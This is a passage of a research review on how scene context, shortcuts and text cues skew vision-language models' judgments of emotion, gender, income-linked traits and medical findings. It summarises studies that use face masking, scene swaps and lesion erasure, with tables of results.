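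| Collection and model | Plain prompt, face visible | Plain prompt, face covered | Detailed prompt, face visible | Detailed prompt, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECO, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| HECO, Llama-3.2-11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| HECO, Gemma-3-12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| EMOTIC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| EMOTIC, Llama-3.2-11B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
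| EMOTIC, Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.8 |

With the plain prompt, covering the face cut scores by 27 to 53 per cent. The models also answered "neutral" more often, although they could still have inferred another emotion from the scene. This is evidence against the idea that models infer emotions from the background alone. Llama's attention maps are further evidence against it, since the model focused on the face, especially the mouth, and did not shift its focus to the body when a patch covered the face.

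Covering the face may exaggerate its role, because a blank patch is unusual and the prompt for covered pictures had different instructions. Covering an equal area elsewhere, with the same instructions, would show how much of the drop came from losing the expression.

The detailed prompt recovered most of the loss, so the pictures still contained usable evidence. Saim and colleagues attribute the recovery to body cues, and the models' descriptions did shift from faces to arms and hands. But the prompt also asked the models to include the setting in the narrative. The researchers noticed that the models described the surroundings in more detail when faces were covered, so some of the recovery may have come from the scene.

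Better evidence that models can read body language comes from BESST, a set of laboratory photographs of people acting out emotions with their faces covered. Gemini scored 51.9 on it with the plain prompt, well above its scores on everyday photographs. The acted poses are easier to read than most everyday ones, and the labels come from what the actors were told to express, not from onlookers' judgments.

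In *Visual and Textual Prompts in VLLMs for Enhancing Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a longer sequence of questions. The model describes the scene first, then body language, other people's emotions and the target's facial muscles before answering. They report substantial gains over earlier prompting methods. Starting with the scene might create an expectation that influences the later steps, which researchers could check by reversing the order.

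### Combining body and scene

Abbas, Umair and Hameed (2026), in *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context*, trained a classifier that combines the outputs of two image encoders to predict EMOTIC's 26 emotion labels. One encoder receives a crop of the person, and the other, a CLIP encoder, receives the full picture. The classifier's mean average precision was 34.52 per cent. This score measures how well it ranks people with a given emotion above people without it, averaged over all the emotions.

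The researchers then tried to reduce the influence of the scene. Subtracting an estimate of the scene's contribution gave 34.42 per cent, and another simplified correction gave 34.04. The differences from the uncorrected result are small and come from single training runs, so they don't show that the corrections did harm. But neither correction showed a benefit, whereas discounting the background had greatly improved CLIP's accuracy on the hardest combinations of birds and backgrounds.

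The labels may explain the contrast. Unlike a bird's species, EMOTIC's labels depend partly on the scene, so removing the scene's influence also removes information that predicts them. Abbas and colleagues similarly suggest that their corrections may have removed part of the signal the classifier needed. They also note that other researchers have reported gains from the full versions of both methods.

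The experiment can't show how much each source contributes, because Abbas and colleagues report no score for either encoder alone. Even a separate score for the scene encoder would be ambiguous, since the full picture includes the person. Separating the two sources would require a third version of the picture with the person removed.

### Giving a strong expression more weight

A face should count for more in judging emotion when it is more expressive. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, studied this with 100 short videos from a game in which two players each choose to split a pot of lottery tickets or try to steal it. Each video shows a player learning the outcome. Annotators judged the player's emotion from the face alone, from a written description of the outcome, or from both.

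Software measured each player's expressivity from movements of the face, head and eyes. For the most expressive third of players, 82 per cent of the judgments based on both face and outcome were closer to the judgments based on the face alone. For the least expressive third, face and outcome had equal influence.

Han and Gratch started from a standard formula for combining the two sources:

P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face) × P(emotion | situation) ÷ P(emotion)

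The symbol ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. Each of the two judgments already includes the prior, P(emotion), and the division prevents it from counting twice. This is the odds calculation for the dog with the swollen eye in another form. The adjusted version adds a weight, w:

P(emotion | face, situation) ∝ P(emotion | face)ʷ × P(emotion | situation)¹⁻ʷ ÷ P(emotion)

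The weight on the face, w, rises linearly from 0.5 for the least expressive face to 1 for the most expressive, where the situation no longer counts. Suppose joy and sadness are equally common, the face favours sadness by 4 to 1, and the situation favours joy by 9 to 1. With w at 0.5, the odds of sadness are √4 to √9, or 2 to 3, so the answer is "joy". With w at 0.8, the odds are about 1.95 to 1, so the answer is "sadness". The answer changes when w is about 0.61.

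The two exponents add up to 1, so the division now cancels the prior entirely, and the formula ignores how common each emotion is. Han and Gratch call the adjustment a heuristic. A full Bayesian model would include expressivity as a variable and estimate its effect from more data.

They also tested the idea on GPT-4o mini, the model from the experiment with swapped dog backgrounds. It received four frames from each video and judged the face, then the outcome, then both together. In the adjusted version, the prompt also contained the expressivity score and told the model to favour the face when the score was high. The results show how closely its ratings of *valence*, meaning how positive or negative the emotion is, matched those of people who had both sources:

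| Information for GPT-4o mini | Correlation with human valence ratings |
|---|---|
| Face only | 0.201 |
| Face and outcome | 0.584 |
| Face, outcome and expressivity score | 0.680 |

Adding the outcome helped about four times as much as adding the score. This supports the case for context, though the human raters also knew the outcome. With one commercial face-reading program, the adjustment slightly reduced the average error but lowered the correlation from 0.653 to 0.620.

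Han and Gratch based the range of weights on the same 100 videos they used to test it, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The situation was also described in a sentence about a game, whereas a visible room competes with the face for the model's attention. The rule measures how much a face moves rather than how reliable it is, so a broad, polite smile would get a high weight, while the still face of someone in severe pain would count no more than the surroundings.

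### Teeth and common emotion words

Some shortcuts are in the face itself, so hiding the scene does not remove them. Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Smiles*, labelled 3,500 close-up photographs of faces by whether the teeth were visible. Teeth were visible in 378 of the 500 happy faces and 112 of the 500 neutral ones.

The researchers asked ten vision-language models to name the emotion on each face, and nearly all did worse when the teeth were hidden. GPT-4o mini, the most accurate, had an average recall (the share of each emotion's faces that it identified, averaged over the seven emotions) of 0.56 with visible teeth and 0.45 without. Some of this gap could be legitimate, because expressions that bare the teeth are often stronger.

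GPT-4o mini also reported whether teeth were visible. On faces where it wrongly reported teeth, its recall fell to 0.33 and it called most of the faces happy, including every surprised one. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the model takes teeth for a smile and a smile for happiness. But the model may have chosen happiness first and then reported teeth to match, since the prompt put the emotion before the teeth and its sample answer paired "Happiness" with visible teeth. Editing only the teeth in a photograph would distinguish between the two explanations.

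Either way, a scene swap would miss this kind of error, because the face stays the same. The two kinds of error can also reinforce each other. If someone bares their teeth in pain at a party, both the teeth and the party could mislead a model into answering "happy".

How common an emotion's name is may also affect how well models recognise it. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on videos divided equally among 11 emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL did better on emotions whose names are more common in English books, with correlations of 0.79 and 0.80. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models favour common emotions because their training data contain more examples of them. With only 11 emotions, it is hard to rule out that rare ones such as contempt are harder to see, and specialised video classifiers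 also struggled with contempt.

### The same expression in conflicting scenes

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have put the same human expression into conflicting scenes and recorded a current vision-language model's answers. The face-masking results show that models use the face when it is visible, but not how they answer when a clear expression contradicts the scene.

*Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a small Qwen3-VL model's internal activity on emotional pictures and on neutral versions, made with an image editor to keep the content as similar as possible. Zhang and colleagues found units in the middle layers that respond to situational cues, and units in later layers that represent the emotion itself. Strengthening these units and the flow of visual information improved the model's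 emotion recognition. If the two groups of units are as distinct as this suggests, researchers could weaken the situational ones and see whether the model's answer changes for a sad face at a party, a test the paper does not include.

The psychology paper *Children's and Adolescent's Use of Context in Judgments of Emotion Intensity* describes pictures of angry, disgusted, sad and fearful faces, at three strengths of expression, in matching, conflicting and neutral contexts. Giving these pictures to a model would show how strong an expression must be to outweigh the scene in the model's judgment. Han and Gratch's rule assumes this threshold.

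Goel and colleagues warn that such obvious conflicts may encourage people to ignore one source instead of combining both. A model that receives each picture in a separate conversation can't learn to expect conflicts, but an odd combination may still have more than one sensible reading. For example, a person crying at a wedding may be happy.

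## The same person in different homes and rooms

A room can also influence judgments about who a person is. Someone who sees a person at a stove from behind may assume the cook is a woman, or conclude from the stove that the cook is poor. Unlike feelings, gender and income don't change from moment to moment. A photograph can't show whether other judgments of this kind, such as whether a person is honest, are correct.

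### Cooks and snowboarders

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a system that describes a photograph by naming the activity, the person doing it and the objects involved. They used about 60,000 labelled web photographs from the imSitu collection, covering 212 activities. Men were the cooks in 33 per cent of the training pictures of cooking. When the trained system labelled new pictures, it named a man as the cook in only 16 per cent.

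The researchers call this *bias amplification*. For each activity, they took the gender that was more common in the training data and compared its share there with its share in the system's answers:

amplification = share in the answers − share in the training data

For cooking, the difference is 17 points (84 − 67). The average was 5.0 points across all activities and 7.2 points for those in which one gender made up at least 70 per cent of the training examples. In a second test, on objects in everyday photographs, the average was 3.6 points. Forks and spoons became even more strongly associated with women, and computer keyboards with men.

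A system can amplify a ratio without misjudging the probabilities in any single picture. Suppose the cook's gender is obvious in half of the pictures and impossible to see in the other half, and 67 per cent of the cooks in each half are women. If the system has to choose, "woman" is its best guess for every cook in the second half. It then labels 33.5 + 50 = 83.5 per cent of all cooks as women, which is almost exactly the observed figure, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure how often the cook's gender was hidden.

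Their remedy adjusts the answers to all the test pictures together. It checks the share of men for each activity, penalises answers that push this share more than 5 points from its value in the training data, and repeats this up to 100 times. On the test pictures, average amplification fell from 4.2 to 2.5 points for activities and from 4.0 to 2.1 points for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the penalty is the same for every picture of an activity, so it corrects the totals without using any more evidence about the person at the stove.

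Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, objected that this remedy needs the whole test set at once and assumes that its proportions match those of the training set. They studied systems that write captions, and wanted the choice between "man" and "woman" to depend on the person rather than on a kitchen or a snowboard. Their method, Equalizer, trains the system on ordinary pictures and on copies in which the picture's average colour covers the people. On the covered copies, the system should be unsure, so the method penalises any difference between the two words:

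confusion penalty = |P("woman") − P("man")|

On an ordinary picture of a woman, the system should be confident, so the method penalises the ratio of the wrong word to the right one:

confidence penalty = P("man") ÷ P("woman")

For a picture of a man, the ratio is inverted. Both penalties allow the system to write "person". If it gives "woman" a probability of 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 for a picture of a woman, the confidence penalty is only 0.4.

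The baseline in the table is the same captioning system with ordinary training.

| Captions | Correct gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, baseline | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| Women, Equalizer | 57.4% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| Men, baseline | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |
| Men, Equalizer | 59.0% | 4.6% | 36.4% |

The captions became more cautious for both women and men, but more accurate only for women. For men, neutral words replaced correct ones, and the share of errors hardly changed. The overall error rate fell from 12.8 to 7.0 per cent, and on a test set with equal numbers of men and women it fell from 19.3 to 8.1 per cent. Training on equal numbers of women and men had almost no effect on errors by itself, probably because women and men still appeared with different objects.

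The results vary more by setting than the paper's title suggests. Errors fell from 27.7 to 18.1 per cent in pictures with kitchens, but rose slightly, from 7.3 to 8.1 per cent, in pictures with snowboards. In the kitchen pictures, the baseline's captions mentioned too few women, with 0.59 for each man when the true ratio was 0.95. About three quarters of the training pictures showed men, and the resulting general bias towards men seems to have outweighed the link between kitchens and women.

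Even with Equalizer, the system wrote "man" about twice as often as "woman" when the people in the images were covered, compared with 3.45 times as often when Burns and colleagues left out the confusion penalty. The labels come from people's captions, and people often write "man" for a snowboarder whose gender they cannot see. The setting can therefore also influence which answer counts as correct, as it can with the emotion labels in EMOTIC.

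### Placing one person in several settings

Phillip Howard, Xin Su and Kathleen Fraser published the Cultural Counterfactuals dataset in March 2026 to run scene swaps on a much larger scale. Thoughtworks, the technology company where Howard and Su work, describes the method in its summary *Cultural counterfactuals*. An image generator produced 7,200 pictures of people from 144 descriptions that combined race, gender and age. The backgrounds were real photographs, without people, of places of worship from six religions, scenes from eight countries, and homes at three income levels. An image editor then placed the same person in each background of one type, for example in low-, middle- and high-income homes.

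Automatic checks removed failed images. The team rejected an image if CLIP scored its similarity to the original background below 0.75 or its similarity to the original picture of the person below 0.85. A program then removed the person from the image, and a Qwen2.5-VL model had to identify the religion, country or income level from what remained, because it might otherwise have guessed the country from the person's apparent ethnicity. When an image failed, the editor tried again up to 25 times, and if necessary with up to four other backgrounds. This produced 59,827 images in 10,331 sets, 2,499 of which show a person in the three kinds of home. People reviewed random samples of 100 images.

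These checks are less strict than copying the person's pixels unchanged, because a similarity score of 0.85 could miss a tenser mouth or a dirtier shirt that the editor added to match a slum. The background check also keeps only settings that a vision-language model recognises easily, so the dataset may produce larger effects than ordinary homes would.

### Salaries, warmth and authority

The team collected more than nine million answers from five open models: Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL3, LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo. They asked the models for keywords about the person and for a recommended salary and rent. To measure the effect of a setting, they compared each amount with the average for the same person across all settings. If a model recommended salaries of 40,000, 45,000 and 50,000 for one woman in three homes, the salary for the first home would be 5,000 below her average. Averaging these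 differences over many people shows whether a setting consistently raises or lowers the amount.

The settings changed the recommended salaries and rents, but Thoughtworks reports that models differed in how they responded to the same backgrounds. Toxic answers were more consistent, mainly targeting certain religions and people in low-income homes.

A follow-up with the same images, *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026), measured how the setting affects judgments of character. The researchers asked six open models which moral, ethical and political values each person held, and collected 4.8 million answers. They counted words that suggest warmth, such as friendliness and morality, and words that suggest competence. When the newer Qwen3.6 model listed ethical values, its warmth score fell from 0.71 in low-income homes to 0.43 in high-income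 ones, while its competence score rose from 0.24 to 0.31. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL also described people as warmer in low-income homes and more competent in high-income ones. In most other comparisons, the setting made little difference to these scores.

Random variation can easily look like an effect of the scene. The researchers also measured how little the lists of values for the same person overlapped between settings, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. For ethical values in the three homes, LLaVA scored 0.83 and Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.70. However, LLaVA's lists differed almost as much when the same setting was repeated, and this variation accounted for at least 98 per cent of its apparent sensitivity to the home. Qwen2.5-VL's differences came almost entirely from the setting. Part of this contrast arose because the researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL with almost no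 randomness and LLaVA with a good deal.

Howard and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their own beliefs. In the survey, people with lower incomes express more support for authority, such as the army, the police and strong leaders. All six models reversed this pattern and attributed such values more to people in richer homes. The rank correlation with the survey ranged from −0.33 to −0.83, where −1 is a complete reversal. These figures are coarse because there are only three income levels, but the agreement among six models is stronger evidence. Larger versions of InternVL3 showed the same reversal.

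When the researchers described the home in words instead of showing it, the average correlation for the four models with usable answers weakened from −0.54 to −0.18. The models had apparently learned part of the association from text, and the pictures strengthened it.

Agreement with the survey also depended on the person's apparent ethnicity. For people who were not Middle Eastern, Qwen3.6 put two homes in the same order as the survey in 48 to 67 per cent of comparisons, depending on the group, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For Middle Eastern people the figure was 11 per cent. This suggests that Qwen3.6 still responded to the home, but in the opposite direction to the survey, since answers that did not vary with the home should agree with the survey about half the time. Howard and colleagues suggest instead that several models assign Middle Eastern people much the same values of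 faith, family and deference in every home.

### Lasting traits and momentary states

None of these questions is about the person's state at that moment. The 144 descriptions varied race, gender and age, not pain, fear or injury, so the images have no labels for a person's state. The images also can't reveal a context override in the strict sense, because a trait like honesty isn't visible in a face and the scene therefore has no visible sign to outweigh. The experiments show that a home can change a model's judgment of a person, but they don't show that it would make the model overlook a visible injury.

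The same method could test whether the home affects how often a model detects that someone is in pain. Researchers could generate each person twice, once at ease and once in obvious pain, place both versions in all three homes, and ask the model whether the person needs help. If the model detected the pain less often in the expensive home, the setting would be overriding the person's state in its judgment. The researchers would have to copy the face unchanged into each home to rule out the image editor as the cause.

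### Fair and unfair inferences

A home is good evidence of a household's income. The homes in Cultural Counterfactuals come from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 63 countries with recorded incomes, so a guess about a household's income can be checked. A home is weaker evidence of what a person pictured in it earns, because that person may be a guest or someone working there, and the people in these images have no connection with the homes.

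"What salary should this person receive?" differs again because it asks for a decision. Pay should depend on the work, which can't be judged from a poor home. An employer who followed a model's lower recommendation would also help keep the person in that home, which the next model could then treat as a reason for low pay. The wording matters even more for rent, because the flat in the picture should affect the rent recommended for that flat, but not what the person should pay for a different one.

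The setting is at best weak evidence of a person's competence or honesty. Suppose a tidy office favoured "competent" by 1.2 to 1 and the prior odds were even. The probability of "competent" would be about 55 per cent. A reference from a former employer could easily outweigh that, but a photograph of a stranger doesn't include one. As with the cooks, if the model has to choose between "competent" and "incompetent", this small difference will lead it to answer "competent" for everyone in the office and "incompetent" for everyone in a setting that slightly favours the other answer.

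Many tests force a choice between answers because this makes models easier to compare. *StylisticBias* (2026) uses 25 questions with two possible answers, such as "insecure" or "confident", including some about wealth, education and housing. Earlier research had linked these judgments to clothing and overall presentation. Clothes usually stay the same in a scene swap, so a model that ignored the home could still judge the person by a worn-out jacket.

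*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) reverses the design by keeping the photograph and editing only the face. In one question, the model chooses which version of the person seems more likely to have a higher level of education. In another, it is told to estimate how people in society might judge, even if their judgments reflect stereotypes, and then chooses which version it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Answering the second question well requires knowledge of the stereotype, so the answer doesn't show that the model would apply the stereotype when assessing a job applicant.

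The questions about values have a similar problem. They begin with "Based on the depicted socioeconomic context", an instruction to use the home, so a large effect of the home partly reflects that instruction. Even if a model's answers matched the survey perfectly, they would reflect only the average for an income group, and Howard and colleagues warn that this does not justify attributing those values to an individual.

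They suggest that refusing may be the better response in such cases. Gemma 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions about values. A more useful answer might describe the home and add that it doesn't show what the person believes, much as Equalizer's captions fall back on "person". But refusals can also be biased. Thoughtworks found that certain backgrounds sharply increased them. A model that answers questions about a woman in a church but refuses the same questions when she is in a mosque is still treating her differently because of the building.

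## Lesions erased from medical images

Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray may show tubes, wires and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and small differences in positioning can reveal which hospital took it. Any of these can predict a disease without being a sign of it.

### Hospitals, chest drains and side markers

The best-known case is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2 per cent were labelled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 per cent were. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A rule based only on the hospital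 of origin reached 0.861, because about 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20 per cent of the other X-rays. A network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

To check the cause, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. The unequal rates improved the network's results on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

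Medical equipment in an image can also mislead a classifier. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a classifier whose AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80 per cent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC of 0.87 did not show how much worse the classifier did on the rest. Like a veterinary collar, a drain is good evidence of the patient's condition. But doctors already know about the collapsed lungs they have drained, and the untreated cases are the ones that can kill. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributes a large part of the gap between male and female patients in the detection of collapsed lungs to drains,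 because the gap was no longer significant when the data were balanced for drains.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the approach of several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive and negative X-rays came from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray raised the log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect.

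A model can perform well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts, because some cues, such as the patient's sex, are recognisable at any hospital. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of these COVID-19 models was probably rare or nonexistent.

### Answers that come from the text

Those classifiers received only images. A vision-language model also receives a question, and sometimes a description of the case, so it may answer from the text without using the image, which is a different fault from relying on the surroundings. If the model gives the same answer when researchers remove the image, the text was enough. If its answer depends on the image but it still reports a lesion after researchers remove only the lesion, something else in the image is contributing.

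In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions from six benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for part of this, but models also described images that did not exist. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose scans and skin photographs that were both missing, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result.

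Asadi and colleagues also trained a small language model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It beat the radiologists' average score by more than 10 per cent. This shows that many of the answers can be worked out from the questions alone, but not that the leading models work them out this way. *SurgCheck* (2026) reports a similar weakness in questions about surgery. Without the image, a specially trained model's accuracy on questions about actions fell only from 79.4 to 72.6 per cent.

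Text can also override an image that a model can read. Buckley (2023) found in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* that even mild suggestions of a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced accuracy on cases that models had answered correctly from the image alone.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) found that a language model given no images scored 55.3 per cent, higher than two of the five vision-language models. One of those two, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question. The study also replaced the X-ray with another patient's while keeping the question the same. The three models that did use the image changed 48 to 54 per cent of their correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label, and 22 to 26 per cent when it had the same label. A model that read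 every X-ray correctly would have changed all of its correct answers in the first case and none in the second.

Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the area that radiologists had marked as showing the finding. These three models changed only 17.5 to 33.5 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 3 to 10 per cent when an equal area in a corner was covered. Many answers therefore did not depend on the marked area. Some of the X-rays had a second marked area that stayed visible, and the unchanged answers could have come from the text or the rest of the image. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 per cent, while the systems scored 50 to 73.

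One proposed remedy is to reward a model for changing its answer when the image changes. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, paired each training image with a similar one that had a different correct answer:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct + 0.5 if the answer for the similar image is different

The resulting model, CORAL, scored 63.3 per cent on 400 medical questions, up from 56.5 per cent before training. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14 to 6 per cent. However, it gave the same answer for the real and the scrambled image 69.8 per cent of the time, up from 51.8 per cent. Its accuracy without any image rose from 34.5 to 50.8 per cent, a larger gain than with the image. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from better use of the text.

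### Painting out the lesion

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used a state swap to test models' reliance on the rest of the image. They used colonoscopy images, chest X-rays, and ultrasound, MRI and CT scans in which experts had outlined the lesions. An editing program filled in each outlined area to blend with the tissue around it. The question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?", stayed the same. The test has 219 images with a lesion and 288 without one.

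For every lesion, the researchers also made a control edit. The same program filled an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion untouched. They counted a lesion as denied if the model answered "absent" or referred the case without deciding. Their main measure is the *evidence sensitivity gap*, or ESG:

ESG = share of lesions denied after erasure − share of lesions denied after the control edit

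For example, MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained, answered "absent" for 90.4 per cent of the lesions after erasure and 14.6 per cent after the control edit. Its ESG is 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758. A perfect model would score 1. A model that always answers "present" would score 0 (0 − 0), as would one that answers "absent" whenever it detects editing (1 − 1).

Nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right on 82.9 to 88.8 per cent of the images that contained a lesion. They still reported the finding on 41.1 to 61.6 per cent of the images from which the lesion had been erased. The table shows five of these models, along with MedScope-4B and the open model it was based on.

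| Model | Correct, lesion present | Finding reported, lesion erased | Finding reported, unedited lesion-free image | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
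| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The five commercial models differ in accuracy by about two points when the lesion is present and by about 20 points when it has been erased. As with the altered animals, a model's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor predictor of how it will answer when the expected feature changes.

### What the controls rule out

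The question cannot be the sole cause, because when Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 of the lesion images with plain grey, none of the nine models reported a finding and all asked for a better image. Asadi and colleagues found that models described images they had not been given, but their basic test did not offer the option of asking for a better image. A description of the patient can also strongly influence the answer, but the questions about erased lesions did not include one. Gurram and colleagues cite a later version of Buckley's study in which a misleading description lowered one model's accuracy from 84 to 28 per cent.

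The models reported disease in 9.0 to 30.9 per cent of the unedited lesion-free images, so a tendency to report disease in almost any medical image does not explain the results for erased lesions. The comparison is imperfect, because the lesion-free colonoscopy images show normal landmarks in the bowel rather than places where a polyp had been. Some of the reports may also be correct, since at least seven of the nine models reported a finding on the same 26 images.

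The control edit shows whether a model answers "absent" merely because the image was edited. It can't show whether a model mistakes the filled-in patch for a lesion, because the real lesion is still there and "present" is the correct answer. Making the same kind of patch in lesion-free images would test this.

The wording of the question accounts for some of the reports. The models reported 37.7 to 53.5 per cent of erased lesions when the question named the finding, and 44.8 to 70.5 per cent when it asked about any abnormality. A "yes" to the broader question may be correct if the image shows another abnormality. In a smaller set, three of the models still reported 36.8 to 66.2 per cent of the erased lesions when given cautionary prompts, solved examples, more reasoning or higher resolution.

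The study does not separate the remaining explanations, which include the surrounding tissue, instruments, traces of the lesion and the edit itself. Only some of these are scene context. If the question is about the bowel, an instrument is scene context, but the tissue next to an erased polyp is part of the subject. A brain tumour can also displace tissue outside its outline, and a model that reports a tumour from this displacement is using real evidence of disease.

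### Specialists' readings of the erased images

To check that the lesions were gone, Gurram and colleagues showed edited and unedited images to a radiologist and a gastroenterologist without telling them which were which. The doctors still saw the lesion in 16 of the 36 images that the main editing program had erased, and judged the other 20 to be free of it. They also reported a lesion in 5 of 36 unedited lesion-free images, so some of the 16 may be false alarms.

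The nine commercial models still reported the finding on the 20 accepted images 43.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 31.7 to 56.1), compared with 64.6 per cent on the 16 rejected images. Leftover signs of disease may therefore have contributed to the overall rate, but they don't seem to explain all of it.

The 43.3 per cent is the best estimate of how often the models reported a finding that a specialist could not see. It comes from only 20 images and one specialist for each type, and more radiologists are still reading the images. An earlier round with two trainee doctors gave weaker support. On the ten erased images where neither trainee saw the finding, the models reported it 26 per cent of the time (confidence interval 10 to 42 per cent).

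The erasures also failed the researchers' own standard, which in practice required the specialists to see no finding in any of the 36 images. The rates for all 219 erased images therefore should not be read as rates of context override.

### Training on erased lesions

MedScope-4B was trained on original images, erased images, control edits and lesion-free images. It reported only 9.6 per cent of the erased lesions in the main test, and its accuracy on images with a lesion was close to that of the commercial models. It reported the erased lesion in one of the 20 erasures that specialists accepted.

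The improvement came from the edited images. After the first training stage, the average ESG was 0.741 for models trained with these images and 0.279 for models trained without them. Training with the same share of "absent" answers but no edited images gave 0.215, so the improvement was not simply a result of learning to answer "absent" more often.

Because the training and test images came from the same editing process, MedScope-4B could have learned to recognise an erasure rather than a missing lesion. The researchers tested an early version of it on 143 lesions that it had found in the original images:

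| Edit | Lesions denied |
|---|---|
| Area away from the lesion filled | 4.2% |
| Ring around the lesion filled | 7.7% |
| Lesion erased, then pasted back | 7.0% |
| Half of the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

The ring shows that editing near the lesion is not enough to make the model deny the lesion, and pasting the lesion back restores most of the correct answers. Some sensitivity to editing remains. MedScope-4B's ESG fell to 0.664 and 0.640 with two editing programs not used in its training, though it stayed above the scores of the three commercial models in that comparison.

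MedScope-4B showed a more serious weakness on new image collections. On one set, it reported only 8.3 per cent of erased lesions as present, but it was right on 47.6 per cent of images with a lesion, compared with 74.1 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. It missed all 48 collapsed lungs in that set and all 100 in another. The first training stage included only four images of collapsed lungs, and the correct answer to most questions that named the condition was "absent". After X-rays of 150 patients with the condition and 150 without it were added to the training data, a new version found 53 of the 100.

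### Unedited colonoscopy images

Doctors do not normally examine images with the lesions painted out, so Gurram and colleagues also used pairs of unedited frames from the same colonoscopy video, one with a polyp and one without. For these pairs, ESG is the share of polyp-free frames in which the model denied that a polyp was present, minus the same share for frames with a polyp. On 103 pairs, MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as its base model, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466.

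Training reduced the number of polyp-free frames on which the model reported a polyp from 15 to 2. But the trained model more often responded with a request for a better image instead of "absent", and it reported slightly fewer real polyps.

A later variant, MedScope-4B-N, was also trained on unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays. On 116 pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training images, its ESG was 0.612, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B. It also scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.466) and GPT-6 Astra (0.302), but its lead over Gemini 4 Argon (0.526) was within the margin of error. However, the variant reported 22.0 per cent of the erased lesions in this collection as present, compared with 8.3 per cent for MedScope-4B.

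In models from the first training stage, one kind of training helped little with the other test. The first two figures for edited images are averages over three training runs.

| Training included | ESG on edited images | ESG on unedited colonoscopy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither edited images nor unedited pairs | 0.279 | 0.214 |
| Edited images only | 0.741 | 0.223 |
| Unedited pairs only | 0.260 | 0.563 |
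| Both | 0.744 | 0.505 |

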